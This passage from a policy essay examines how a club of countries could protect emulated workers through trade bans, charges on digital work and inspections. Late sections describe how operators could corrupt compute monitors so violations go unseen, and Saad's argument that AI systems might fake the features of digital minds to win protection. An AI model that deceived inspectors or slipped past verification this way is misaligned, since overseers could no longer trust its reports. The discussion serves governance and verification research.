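Under the Kyoto Protocol, companies could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a refrigerant. Barrett cites Michael Wara's finding that the credits could bring in almost twice as much as the refrigerant. This gave companies a reason to make more refrigerant to have more HFC-23 to destroy. Similarly, if a fund paid employers more per hour of rest than the rest cost, they could profit by creating emulations just to let them rest.

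The fund would do better to pay for things a country needs only once, such as an inspectorate and secure storage. It could also make its payments conditional. Victor reports that the ozone treaty's committee helped tie funding to data reporting, and that a threat to withhold money from Mauritania got almost immediate results.

### Smuggling and the CFC-11 episode

As the limits tightened, smugglers began selling CFCs to people who still had old refrigerators and air conditioners. The OECD gives an estimate of 20,000 tonnes a year for illegal trade in the 1990s. Developing countries could still make CFCs, and anyone could trade recycled ones, so smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled. In 1997 the members agreed to require licences for imports and exports, but rejected a proposal to ban trade with members that did not set up a licensing system.

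A grace period would cause a bigger problem for emulated work than it does under the Montreal Protocol. The protocol limits each member's consumption of CFCs, including imports, so members could not legally import unlimited amounts of cheap CFCs from a country in its grace period. A welfare floor does not limit imports, so a country given ten years to adopt the floor after joining the club could sell $100 drawings to the other members throughout that time. The club would need to impose a border charge on new members until they had adopted the floor.

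The most serious known violation came after CFC production should have ended everywhere. Rigby and colleagues, in a 2019 paper that Abman and colleagues cite, used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace a rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Emissions fell again after China tightened enforcement.

The ban on trade with non-parties did not help, because China was a member. The treaty lets members suspend a country that breaks the rules, and that country could then lose its trading rights, but as of 2022 they had never done so. Measurements of the air exposed the violation, whereas mistreatment of emulations would leave no such outside signal. Barrett argues that trade penalties have to apply to members that break the rules as well as to countries that stay out. Otherwise a country can avoid them by joining and doing nothing.

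### The ban on HFCs

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced earlier refrigerants. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment also bans trade in HFCs with countries that have not ratified it, but only from 1 January 2033.

More than 160 countries have ratified the amendment, although its trade ban has not begun. They may be acting early to avoid the ban, but the Fund, the substitutes and three decades of experience with the treaty may also have encouraged them to ratify, so the ban alone probably does not explain such wide participation.

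The Montreal Protocol's practice of adding one group of chemicals at a time could suit a welfare floor for emulated workers. A treaty could begin with rules on consent and storage, like the lower level of a tiered club, and later add rules on rest through an amendment with its own trade ban. Countries that rejected the amendment would lose only the trade it covered. Barrett has long favoured narrow agreements like this, and was still calling for them in January 2024, according to Project Syndicate's *Scott Barrett*.

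### What an emulation club could refuse to trade

Each of the treaty's restrictions has a rough equivalent for emulations.

| What Article 4 covers | Example from the ozone treaty | Equivalent for emulations |
|---|---|---|
| The thing itself | CFCs | Copies of emulations, and licences to run them |
| Products containing it | Refrigerators | A robot with an emulation inside |
| Products made with it | Circuit boards | Engineering drawings |
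| Technology to make or use it | CFC factories | Brain scanners and the hardware that runs emulations |

A ban on sending emulations to lax jurisdictions has the strongest moral case, because it stops people in the club from sending someone to be mistreated. It would be hard to enforce because emulations, unlike CFCs, can be copied, so a single smuggled emulation could supply every employer in the world. The ban should cover only exports, since a ban on imports would turn away the emulations that most need the club's protection.

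A robot with an emulation inside is easier to police, because once it crosses the border, the emulation is in the club's territory and inspectors can apply the club's own laws to it. The drawings remain the hardest product to police and are probably the most valuable.

The club could copy the exemption for non-parties that comply. A country might maintain good minimum welfare standards but refuse to join for domestic reasons, as Colombia limited its use of CFCs before it joined the ozone treaty. The club would have to check who was certifying such a country's compliance. De Anzizu describes how wildlife traders passed banned goods through countries outside the treaty on endangered species to make the trade look legal. That treaty's members responded by refusing a non-party's documents unless it had told members which authorities and scientific institutions were responsible for them.

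### Refusing the hardware

Hardware is physical, so customs officers can stop it, and few companies can make the most advanced chips. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, has supplied the machines that print them. If emulations needed chips like these and the chipmaking countries belonged to the club, the club would control a supply that a lax jurisdiction could not easily replace. The founders of the ozone treaty had a similar advantage because they made almost all the world's CFCs.

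A hardware ban would not have to cut off the supply of chips completely. If smuggling costs and inferior chips raised the price of an emulation-hour in the lax jurisdiction from $1.00 to $1.40, its drawings would cost $128, the same as the club's, and the club would not need to know anything about them.

But the computers that run emulations can also run hospitals, whereas a CFC factory makes only CFCs. A complete ban on selling computers to non-members would hurt people who had nothing to do with emulations, and a partial ban would require the club to check what buyers did with their computers. Hardware already in a non-member country would keep working for years. The ban would also push other countries to build their own chip industries, and the club would then lose its main source of leverage.

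Emulations in the lax jurisdiction could suffer in the meantime. If the price of computing rose by 40%, 3.2 hours of rest after an eight-hour shift would cost $0.56 per working hour instead of $0.40, and an employer who offered it voluntarily might stop. The ban would help only if it led the government to join or moved the work to a country with a floor.

### Whether a ban suits a rights violation better than a charge

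With a ban, the club doesn't charge a fee for mistreatment, so it doesn't have to set one. A ban can also protect more emulations in the running example. With the $28 charge, the club's buyers ordered 800 batches of drawings a year. If the club instead banned drawings from the lax jurisdiction and its own firms could supply all 800 batches at $128, the result would be as follows.

| Emulation-hours a year | Free trade | $28 charge | Ban |
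|---|---|---|---|
| Work without a floor | 70,000 | 28,000 | 0 |
| Work under the floor | 0 | 28,000 | 56,000 |
| Rest under the floor | 0 | 11,200 | 22,400 |
| Total hours lived | 70,000 | 67,200 | 78,400 |

The ban does better than the charge on every row of the table. Even someone who values each additional hour of worthwhile life would prefer it, provided that protected hours are at least as good as unprotected ones. But this result depends on the club having enough hardware. Without it, the price would rise above $128, buyers would order less, and fewer emulations would live. The ban would also shift work from some emulations to others, and employers might delete the ones that lost it.

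Unlike a matched charge, a ban gives an exporter no credit for partial protection. Article 4's exemption does not change this, because it applies to countries, not companies.

The ozone treaty is also a weaker precedent for an absolute prohibition than it seems. Its members went on trading CFCs with one another for years, and developing countries had ten years longer than the rest to phase them out. The treaty's trade penalties were for staying out. If a right not to be copied without consent is like a right not to be enslaved, no country should get ten years to start respecting it. A grace period is easier to defend for rest and retirement, which cost more to provide and require new hardware.

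### Whether AI could be the substitute

CFC substitutes made the ban cheaper to obey and the treaty easier to join. The obvious substitute for an emulated worker is an AI system that does the same work and has no experiences that matter morally. If such a system cost no more than an unprotected emulation, buyers would have little reason to want the $100 drawings, and a lax jurisdiction would give up little by adopting a floor.

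Such systems may well arrive before human emulation, since AI already does some of the work that Hanson imagined for emulations. The ozone treaty suggests that regulation could speed up the change. In 1989 DuPont expected products and methods without fluorocarbons to replace about 32% of CFC use by 2000. Four years later it expected 49%. Some manufacturers found they could redesign circuit boards to need no cleaning, which saved Texas Instruments more than $300,000 a year.

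Some people, though, might want an emulation because it resembles a human, such as a client who wants a particular lawyer's judgement or a family that wants a relative's company. A treaty could allow such uses under strict minimum standards, as the Montreal Protocol allowed "essential uses" of CFCs until alternatives existed.

The greater risk is that the substitute causes harm too. The first replacements for CFCs still damaged the ozone layer, though much less, and the HFCs that followed them warmed the climate. Lundberg and colleagues estimate that each 1% cut in a country's limit for the earlier replacements was associated with a rise of about 0.2% in its HFC emissions. Chemists could measure what HFCs did to the atmosphere, but there is no agreed test for whether an AI system has experiences. A ban on unprotected emulations could move their work to AI systems that also suffer and that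 no minimum standard protects.

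## Charging for digital work that passes no customs post

Customs officers can hold a container of steel or refrigerators until the importer pays a charge or produces a document, but not the $100 drawings in the running example, which reach the buyer as an email attachment. Most emulated work would arrive this way, so a club that wanted to tax or block it would first have to find somewhere other than customs to do so.

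### What a tariff needs

To charge a tariff, a government needs a point of collection, a value to tax, and an origin that determines the rate. All three can be missing when emulations abroad produce a legal brief, a design file or a piece of code.

| | Point of collection | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal brief | The client downloads an encrypted file that looks like any other traffic | A monthly fee also covers calls and advice | The law firm's office and its computers may be in different countries |
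| Design file | The client may study it on a foreign server and never download it | A company buying from its own subsidiary can set any price | The emulations may move to another country halfway through the job |
| Code | The program may run abroad and send only its results | Updates arrive every day without a separate price | Workers in several countries may write parts of one program |

A tariff is still possible despite these difficulties. The World Trade Institute's *WTO Moratorium for Tariffs on Electronic Transmissions from Nostalgia to Pragmatism* (2026) points out that data packets are electronic impulses, which customs law could in principle treat as an importable good. But the recipient would probably have to pay the duty, and many countries' customs laws do not provide for duties on intangible goods. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) adds that officials would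 have to decide when a transmission counts as imported.

Unreliable prices are common. *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026), reports that 49% of American imports of digitally deliverable services in 2023 were between affiliated companies. Such companies can set the prices they charge each other to reduce their taxes, and could do the same to reduce a tariff.

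Officials need to know the value and origin of digital work to apply a uniform club tariff. If they instead charged for each embedded emulation-hour, wherever the emulation ran, they would need the number of hours, which invoices don't normally state.

### What WTO members may now charge

In 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions. They never made this moratorium permanent but usually renewed it about every two years. Jose describes it as soft law, because no member could enforce it through the WTO's dispute procedure. It lapsed in 1999 and 2003 when ministerial conferences broke down over other matters, and members later revived it.

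At the conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, the United States wanted to extend the moratorium for nearly five years, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted two. It lapsed on 30 March. The WTO's General Council met on 5 and 6 October but took no decision on the moratorium, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

Sixty-six WTO members (67 by some counts) are going ahead with an Agreement on Electronic Commerce that keeps the ban among themselves. They account for about 70% of world trade, and the agreement takes effect once 45 members have ratified it (Junio, *MC14 in Yaoundé*, 2026). Other members dispute the agreement's place in the WTO and object to the group using WTO staff and institutions without the whole membership's consent (Trade β Blog, *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status*, 2026). In October the United States criticised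 the WTO's director-general for agreeing to receive ratifications as the agreement's depositary, and the EU defended her (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’*, 2026).

Nobody defined "electronic transmission" in 1998, and Jose sets out three readings of the term.

- **Narrow:** the moratorium covered only the signal, so a country could still charge duty on the content. Indonesia took this view and created a tariff line for software and other digital goods, but set the rate at zero.
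- **Intermediate:** it covered products that people once traded in physical form, such as films and software. This would include the design file and the code, but not the legal brief, which is a service.
- **Broad:** it covered the signal and everything the signal carries, including all three.

The EU has long held that electronic transmissions can include services, and that customs duties do not apply to services at all.

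A WTO member that has made no other promise may now put a customs duty on imported drawings. No country has yet done so, and many have promised not to. The Agreement on Electronic Commerce adopts the broad reading, as does a separate statement in which 23 members, including the United States, Britain and Japan, agreed not to charge one another such duties from 8 May 2026. Two large regional agreements in Asia and the Pacific also ban them, as do several recent trade deals between the United States and individual countries.

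These promises would restrict a club for emulations, because members that had joined the Agreement on Electronic Commerce could not put customs duties on drawings from a lax jurisdiction that had also joined. The lax jurisdiction would therefore have a good reason to sign the agreement.

But the promises concern customs duties, and a government can also tax what people buy inside its territory. In Canada's agreement with Jordan, *Article 3-1 Customs Duties on Products Delivered by Electronic Means* (Global Affairs Canada) bans customs duties on electronic deliveries but allows internal taxes on them if those taxes comply with the rest of the agreement. The Agreement on Electronic Commerce (WTO, 2026) does not cover government procurement, so a government could refuse to buy work by unprotected emulated workers without breaching that agreement, although it might breach others.

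### The business buyer

Governments already collect a great deal of value-added tax (VAT), a tax on consumption, on digital imports. A seller normally charges VAT and passes it to the government, and businesses reclaim the VAT they pay on their own purchases. When a business buys a service from abroad, many governments use a reverse charge, in which the buyer declares the tax instead. At a VAT rate of 20%, an engineering firm that buys the $100 drawings declares $20. If VAT applies to everything the firm sells, it deducts the same $20 and owes no VAT on the purchase.

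A charge for emulated work could use the same declaration. The buyer would enter 70 emulation-hours, attach the exporter's evidence about rest and other protections, and pay up to $28. A buyer without evidence would pay a default amount. The buyer can insist on the exporter's records before signing a contract, so the charge could vary with how the exporter treated its emulations. The buyer also has premises and a bank account in the club, so the government can collect the charge.

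Buyers would have more reason to cheat than they do under VAT. A firm that can deduct the whole $20 of VAT gains nothing by hiding the purchase, whereas hiding it from the emulation charge would save $28. But most firms want to record what they spend, because business expenses reduce their income tax. A club could disallow that deduction when the buyer had not declared the emulation-hours. At a 25% tax rate, this would cost the buyer $25 on the $100 drawings, almost as much as the $28 charge it had avoided. Australia already has a similar rule to counter tax avoidance, which disallows deductions for certain payments that very large groups make to related companies in places with tax rates below 15%.

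The reverse charge misses consumers and many small businesses because they are not registered for VAT. It can also miss work done inside one company. A manufacturer that runs its own emulations in a lax jurisdiction doesn't buy the drawings from anyone, so there may be no invoice. Hebous and colleagues identify such internal supplies as a gap in VAT law that needs particular attention. The gap could be very large for emulations, since any company with enough foreign hardware could move its engineering department abroad and keep the same staff.

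### The registered foreign seller

Few consumers would file a tax declaration for a $5 app. More than 60 countries therefore require foreign sellers to register, charge VAT and send it to the country where the customer lives. Cambodia introduced such a system in 2021, and the World Trade Institute reports that Facebook, Google and Microsoft have registered there and collect its 10% VAT.

The seller knows how many emulation-hours went into a product and how it treated the workers, so the charge could in principle vary with treatment. But the seller would be reporting on itself, so the club would need independent verifiers, as CBAM does.

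Small sellers with nothing to lose in the club could ignore the requirement. In 2018, American states gained the power to make out-of-state sellers collect sales tax, but revenue rose only modestly at first. Hebous and colleagues think this is consistent with many large online sellers already having collected the tax. That gives little reassurance that small sellers would comply, and an emulation business could be tiny on paper while running thousands of copies of one engineer.

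### The platform

App stores and online marketplaces deal with many small sellers. Governments can make a platform liable for the VAT on sales that go through it, especially if it controls the payment or the terms of sale. A platform could report the price, seller and buyer of each piece of emulated work. It would not know how the seller had produced the work, but it could require a certificate from each seller and add the full charge if the seller had none. This would not cover work sold through direct contracts, which would probably include the most valuable work, such as engineering for a large manufacturer.

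Digital services taxes are a harsher way to tax platforms. They apply to a company's gross revenue from certain digital services in a country, usually online advertising and marketplaces, even if the company has no office there or makes no profit. Governments introduced them because ordinary income tax often missed the profits of large technology companies that sold to their residents from abroad.

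The companies have passed much of the cost on. Before France introduced its tax, a French study predicted that consumers would bear about 55% of it, businesses using the platforms about 40%, and the large internet companies only 5%. Google now adds surcharges to advertising in several countries with these taxes, including 5% in Austria. Hebous and colleagues also find that imports of digital services fell relative to other services in countries that adopted the taxes, which is consistent with buyers paying more.

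A tax on technology companies' profits fails if it raises the price buyers pay, but a charge matched to the welfare floor is meant to raise that price. The charge works if the buyer pays $128 for drawings made without the floor.

The thresholds in these taxes would suit emulated work less well. Britain taxes only groups with at least £500 million of worldwide revenue from the listed services and more than £25 million from British users. Eighteen groups paid in 2020–21, and five of them paid about 90% of the total. A charge with similar thresholds would be easy to administer, but an employer could stay below them by copying its workforce into a hundred small companies.

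The United States regards many digital services taxes as discrimination against American companies. It has threatened and used trade penalties against countries with such taxes under Section 301 of its Trade Act, which targets foreign practices it considers unfair. Canada abandoned its tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. By May 2026 nine trading partners, including Argentina, Indonesia and Malaysia, had promised the United States not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against its companies "in law or in fact".

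The words "in fact" could matter a great deal to an emulation club. The World Trade Institute reports concern that the United States might challenge even Cambodia's VAT, because so many digital suppliers are American. If most firms that ran unprotected emulations came from one powerful country, a neutrally worded charge would still fall mainly on that country's firms, and its government could retaliate in the same way.

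### The payment

A withholding tax is a tax the payer deducts before sending money abroad. Business customers usually do this themselves. Uruguay has extended withholding to online films and music by making financial intermediaries, such as card companies, withhold the tax when residents pay foreign suppliers. Paraguay uses both methods for digital services.

A bank can see the amount of a payment and the account that receives it, but not how many emulation-hours it covers. A flat rate for each country would therefore be easiest to apply, and would make the withholding tax resemble a club tariff. The club could vary the rate a little by certifying foreign employers it had checked and telling banks to withhold less from payments to them.

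The exporter might simply add the tax to its price. If it insists on receiving $100 after a tax at rate w, the buyer has to pay

100 / (1 − w)

A club that wanted the drawings to cost $128 would therefore withhold 21.9% of that price, or $28. If it withheld 28%, the buyer would pay about $139.

Companies can avoid withholding when they owe each other money and settle only the difference. If the club's manufacturer owes a foreign subsidiary $100 for drawings, and the subsidiary owes it $100 for machine parts, no payment passes through a bank. Tax treaties also restrict withholding. Many prevent a country from taxing a foreign company's business profits unless the company has a permanent place of business there, though some allow a tax on technical services. A club might have to renegotiate hundreds of treaties before it could use this method widely, unless it could show its charge fell outside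 them.

### The data centre and Mahroum's levy on AI-hours

Emulations' work can be measured more directly at the computers that run them. In an article in the Taipei Times, Sami Mahroum, who has held posts at the OECD and the business school INSEAD, proposes a tax on "AI-hours", the computing time that AI systems spend on productive tasks. Mahroum argues that cloud companies already keep precise records of computing time to bill their customers, and that these records could be used to audit the tax.

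The article gives the example of an American law firm that replaces 25 paralegals, each paid $65,000 a year, with an AI system that reviews contracts. Each paralegal worked 2,000 hours a year and so cost $32.50 an hour. The system uses 50,000 AI-hours, and the firm pays 15% of what the same number of paralegal hours would have cost:

50,000 × $32.50 × 15% = $243,750

If the firm's lawyers still made the main decisions and used AI only to help them, the rate would be 5%. Auditors would check which rate applied. If people meaningfully handled fewer than 40% of the cases, the firm would have to pay the higher rate.

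The calculation assumes that an hour of computing replaces an hour of human work, since 25 paralegals also work 50,000 hours a year. Yet Mahroum says elsewhere in the article that AI can finish in minutes what takes a lawyer hours. If the system needed only 5,000 hours, the tax would fall to $24,375, even though all 25 paralegals had lost their jobs. Emulations raise the same problem. Emulated engineers running at ten times human speed would finish the 70 hours of work on the drawings in seven hours, so a charge on clock time would be $2.80 instead of $28. The meter would have to record how much computation the emulations used.

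Mahroum wants the tax to raise revenue and encourage companies to keep people involved in the work. He does not discuss the welfare of AI systems, and his tax would do little for emulations. At the paralegals' rate it comes to about $4.88 an hour, or $341 on the $100 drawings, whether or not the workers rested. It might even discourage rest. Drawings made under the floor take 70 hours of work and 28 hours of rest, all on the same hardware. Rest is not a productive task, so Mahroum's definition should exclude it, but a cloud bill would show only the total of 98 hours. An employer taxed on the bill would pay $478, $137 more than one that allowed no rest. A welfare charge would require evidence of what the emulations did in each metered hour, which is the subject of "Finding out how emulations abroad are treated".

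Cloud bills would also miss companies that run AI on their own computers. Mahroum proposes that these companies register powerful hardware and estimate their usage every quarter, and that inspectors compare the estimates with the hardware's capacity and electricity use. This could work in a country that wanted to collect the tax, but a lax jurisdiction would have no reason to keep such a register for a foreign club. The club could demand records from a cloud company that also did business in its territory, but exporters could then switch to one that did not.

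For imports, Mahroum proposes a "digital border adjustment mechanism" modelled on the carbon one. Firms would disclose the AI-hours in the goods and digital services they traded, so that countries without the tax could not undercut those with it. Mahroum says this would not be difficult because multinationals already have to document the prices they charge their own subsidiaries. This is optimistic, because those documents cover only dealings within a corporate group, and the drawings may come from an unrelated company. Hebous and colleagues also consider prices within groups one of the weak points of international taxation.

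### The IMF economists' case against narrow taxes

Hebous and colleagues argue against narrow taxes on digital business, and several of their reasons apply to Mahroum's levy, though they do not discuss it. A tax on all automated services would be hard to define and would soon go out of date as technology changed. If one firm sells AI work to another, which uses it to make something for a third, a tax on each firm's revenue would also fall on the same work more than once. On proposals to tax AI, they say the important question is who ends up bearing the cost, which may not be the company that sends the money to the government.

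They prefer a broad VAT on everything that consumers buy. They estimate that VAT on all digital services, domestic and imported, could supply up to about 12% of tax revenue in rich countries. Digital services taxes raise less than 0.1% in most countries that have them. Estimates for customs duties on digital products that have replaced physical imports range from 0.01% to 0.33% of government revenue.

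This argument is strong against taxing AI to raise money but weaker against a charge meant to correct a harm. Hebous and colleagues accept that a corrective tax on a particular digital activity could in principle be justified, for example if the activity were addictive. VAT cannot correct harm to emulations because it takes no account of how employers treat them. At 20%, a consumer would pay $120 for drawings made without the floor and $153.60 for drawings made with it, so VAT would widen the price gap from $28 to $33.60. The club could use the VAT system to collect a charge for such harm, but that charge would have to be separate from VAT itself.

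The problem of definition would remain. An exporter could say that people, or an AI system with no experiences, had made its drawings, and the file would look the same. Work done by people would probably cost much more than $100, so the price could help inspectors judge the first claim. It would be less help in telling an emulation from another kind of AI.

### An order through a third country

Suppose a shop in the club orders a stock-control program that takes 70 emulation-hours to write and costs $100 in a lax jurisdiction. If the shop buys the program directly, it also owes a $28 charge. Suppose instead that the shop buys from an intermediary in a third country that has a floor and pays no club charge. The intermediary orders the program from the lax jurisdiction, adds $5 and sends an invoice from its own address.

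| How the shop buys the program | Price | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | $100 | $28.00 | $128.00 |
| Through the intermediary, with the charge based on its address | $105 | $0.00 | $105.00 |
| Through the intermediary, with the buyer liable and the hours proved | $105 | $28.00 | $133.00 |
| Through the intermediary, with the buyer liable and no records | $105 | $36.40 | $141.40 |

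If the club looks only at the intermediary's address, the shop saves $23. Companies already route digital services through third countries, probably partly for tax reasons. Hebous and colleagues identify seven jurisdictions that add little value to the computer services they export. In some of them, domestic work and profits make up 24–38% of the value of those exports, compared with at least 85% elsewhere. The seven jurisdictions' share of other countries' digital-service imports rose from about 21% in 2005 to nearly 29% in 2023.

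Trade agreements use rules of origin to deal with rerouted goods. A rule might say that a product comes from the third country only if at least 40% of its value was added there. The intermediary adds $5 of the program's $105 price, or about 5%, so the program would fail. But if the intermediary belonged to the same corporate group as the employer in the lax jurisdiction, the group could have it pay the employer only $50 for the program. The intermediary would then appear to add $55, or 52%, and the program would pass, although the same emulations had written it in the same place.

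The *Annexes to the African Continental Free Trade Area Protocol on Digital Trade* (2025) include an annex on the origin of digital products. Jose explains that a product must meet the annex's criteria to qualify for duty-free treatment. These criteria depend partly on who owns and controls the business. That suits an agreement meant to help African companies, but it would not help emulations, because a company owned and managed in Nairobi could rent emulated workers in any country.

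A club would do better to base the charge on where each emulation ran while it worked than to treat the whole program as originating in the last country involved, as customs rules for goods often do. Under a last-country rule, an employer could run its emulations in a lax jurisdiction for 69 hours, then avoid the charge by moving them to a country with a floor for the final hour. Under an hourly charge, the employer would still owe $27.60 for the 69 unprotected hours.

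Making the buyer liable would capture much of the emulated work that rerouting hides. The shop would owe the charge on all the emulated work in the program, whoever sold it, and would pay the default amount if the records were missing. Buying directly would then be cheapest, so the shop would have no reason to use the intermediary. If it used one anyway, it would want the employer's records passed on, because having them would save the shop $8.40.

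A small shop could not check whether those records were true. The club could hold it responsible only for what it should have noticed, such as a price far too low for the human programmers named on the invoice, and set stricter obligations for large companies. Even a large company would struggle to check a program built from thousands of components made by different suppliers. The club would probably have to exempt small amounts of emulated work, as the EU exempts small importers from CBAM, and watch for suppliers that split large jobs to stay under the limit.

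### Emulated work inside a physical product

Now suppose that a factory in the third country buys $100 of software from the lax jurisdiction and installs it in 20 thermostats, which it sells to the club for $50 each. The thermostats pass through a customs post with a form that lists their price and gives the country of assembly as their origin, but doesn't mention the emulations. The missing charge is $28 on a shipment worth $1,000, or $1.40 for each thermostat.

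That is too small a share of the price for a rule like the EU's to cover, as with the machine built from the $100 drawings. Ignoring it would still put the club's own thermostat makers at a slight disadvantage, because they would pay $128 for the same software. Some of them might move their design work abroad as a result.

The charge matters more when a product is unique and most of its cost is design. If an artificial leg made for one patient contains $60 of materials and $100 of emulated design work, the missing $28 is 17.5% of its cost. The club could list such products, much as the EU lists goods for CBAM, and require importers to declare the emulation-hours that went into them. Customs officers could hold the leg until the importer declared the hours. The importer could avoid customs by having the design file sent to a workshop inside the club and the leg made there. The workshop, as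 the buyer of the design, would then have to declare the hours.

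## Finding out how emulations abroad are treated

When a buyer declares the 70 emulation-hours behind the $100 drawings, both that figure and any evidence that the workers rested come from the employer's records. To check those records, a club would need to know whether emulations did the work, how many hours they spent on it and how they were treated. Outsiders can measure the power and chips used to run an emulation. But the only evidence that an emulation went without rest, or never agreed to be copied, may be in its employer's files and its own memory.

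### What each kind of evidence could show

| Evidence | Were emulations used? | For how many hours? | How did they fare? | What the operator could falsify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power use | Perhaps, if emulations draw power in a recognisable pattern | A rough total | No | Its account of what used the power |
| Hardware register | No | An upper limit | No | The number or location of its machines |
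| Metered computing | No | A good total | No, because work and rest look alike | Which hours it calls rest |
| Run logs | Yes | Yes | Partly, through rest periods, copies and deletions | Any entry it can write itself |
| Interviews with emulations | Yes | Roughly | Yes, if they can speak freely | Whom the inspectors meet |
| On-site audits | Yes | Partly | Partly | What the inspectors find that day |

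Inspectors could also compare an employer's computing with its output. Under the floor, each batch of drawings takes 98 hours of computing, including 28 of rest. An employer that sold 100 batches and used only 7,000 hours of computing cannot have let its emulations rest at full speed. One that used 9,800 hours might have given them that rest, or it might have had them spend the extra 2,800 hours making 40 more batches for someone else.

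### How much inspectors could measure today

Researchers who want to verify international agreements about AI similarly need to know what other people's chips are doing. Total computing hours are the easiest part to find out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that cloud companies already record their customers' power and network use, as well as the computing time they bill for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a register in which owners would report which chips they have and where they keep them. Such a register would limit how many emulation-hours a country could plausibly claim or hide.

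It is harder to tell what the chips were doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of one Nvidia chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their software could tell with 97% accuracy, from five seconds of recording, whether the chip was training a model, running one or doing something else. Nobody can yet train such software to recognise an emulation, because none exist to record.

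*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that might suit emulations better, because it is trained only on permitted work and flags everything else. It caught all 188 episodes of AI training that Kimpson had hidden among declared work on one chip, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Its weak point is that inspectors would have to record a baseline of permitted work on the operator's own machines. If the operator corrupted that recording, the monitor could miss violations with no sign that it was failing.

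Logs are more informative than power use, provided they are complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors keep a timestamped digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that the work it declared matches the fingerprints. This would expose undeclared work, but others would have to judge whether the declared work was acceptable.

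*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the options for verification into six layers: security features inside chips, taps on the data passing between them, sensors for things such as power, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The three that rely on people are the closest to ready. Operators could probably get round the technical layers until researchers make much more progress.

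A club for emulations would need more complete monitoring than these methods are expected to provide. Baker and colleagues think external sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. A 1% error could be tolerable in carbon accounting, but in a country that runs a million emulations, it could leave 10,000 people unaccounted for.

Another standard check is to rerun part of the declared work and see whether the results match. Baker and colleagues include it, as does *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty. Rerunning an hour of an emulation's work would make someone live through that hour again, so inspectors would repeat any suffering it involved.

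Logs of an emulation would also be records of someone's thoughts. Confidential computing, a security feature of some chips, could help protect privacy by letting an approved program read encrypted data and report only a result, such as whether each worker had its 3.2 hours off. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions are secure enough to rely on. They also warn that meeting a technical rule can fail to achieve the rule's purpose. The program might count 3.2 hours alone in an empty virtual room as time off, even if the emulation got no rest.

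### Concealment, faking and washing

Inspections would also change how employers behave. Saad's *Three kinds of digital minds governance* warns that penalties for creating systems with the indicators of a mind would encourage developers to conceal those indicators. Worse, developers might remove the indicators but keep whatever made the systems matter morally. Laws that protect digital minds would tempt developers in similar ways, and either kind of law could drive them to other jurisdictions.

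Saad expects deception in the other direction too, because an AI system that would benefit from protection has a reason to look like a digital mind and fake interests it doesn't have. Governments might then protect so many systems that the arrangement collapses, or withdraw protections that real digital minds need. Even if governments prevented the fakery, systems could try to actually acquire the features that qualify them for protection, and there might soon be more protected minds than a state could support.

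A club's choice of instrument would affect how exporters might try to deceive it. A charge on emulation-hours gives them a reason to describe emulations as ordinary AI, while a fund that pays for emulations' rest gives them a reason to describe ordinary AI as emulations. A club that used both would have to make sure that each firm reported the same number of emulations to the fund and the tax office.

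In *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*, Saad describes another likely deception, "ethical treatment washing", in which a company makes cheap changes to an interface so that digital minds seem happy to customers, whether or not they are. This would be easy with emulations, since a client on a video call would see only the face and pleasant office that the employer's software displayed, and could not tell whether the emulation really worked there. Saad adds that companies could hide mistreatment by keeping quiet about the systems they use internally, which would include an engineering department that never deals with customers.

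### Whether to believe what emulations say

Baker and colleagues argue that whistleblowers and interviews work because large AI projects employ many people, and large groups find it hard to keep secrets. A firm staffed by emulations might employ very few humans, so the witnesses would mostly be emulations. Since no human emulation exists, we can only infer how valuable their testimony would be.

There is a good argument for trusting emulations' reports about themselves more than those of other digital minds. A language model has learned from human writing how people describe exhaustion, so it can produce a convincing description without being exhausted. A faithful emulation's report of exhaustion would come from the same processes that would lead the original person to report it. If we trust the person's reports because of what causes them, we have much the same reason to trust the emulation's.

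This argument cannot show that emulations are conscious. A copy that reproduced all the causes of human speech would complain of tiredness even if it felt nothing, so its complaint should not convince someone who doubts that software can feel. But if a club has already decided to protect emulations, their testimony could be the best available evidence of which conditions they find hard to bear.

The way emulations are selected would make much of that evidence unreliable. Hanson expects a few people to supply most of the copies, and Caplan expects employers to choose the most docile. The invented figures below compare testimony from an ordinary person's emulation with testimony from one that an employer chose because it rarely complains.

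| | Ordinary person | Person chosen for docility |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is content when treated well | 90% | 99% |
| Says it is content when treated badly | 10% | 90% |
| "I am content" multiplies the odds of good treatment by | 9 | 1.1 |
| A complaint multiplies the odds of bad treatment by | 9 | 10 |

The docile worker's reassurance is almost worthless as evidence that it is treated well, though a complaint from it would still be strong evidence of mistreatment. Inspectors would learn more from interviewing ten emulations of different people than a thousand copies of the same person, because the copies share the same reluctance to complain. The docile worker may also really be content, since some people mind long hours less than others and the employer may have found one of them.

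Editing is a more serious problem, because it could stop a worker from complaining without relieving its distress. Inspectors could compare a worker with the stored scan of the person it came from, but learning a job also changes a brain. Hanson's forecast of low wages assumes about a thousand useful adjustments to emulated minds, so employers would have commercial reasons to make many edits. A club might have to require employers to register every edit, and treat an unregistered one as a violation even if nobody could say what it did.

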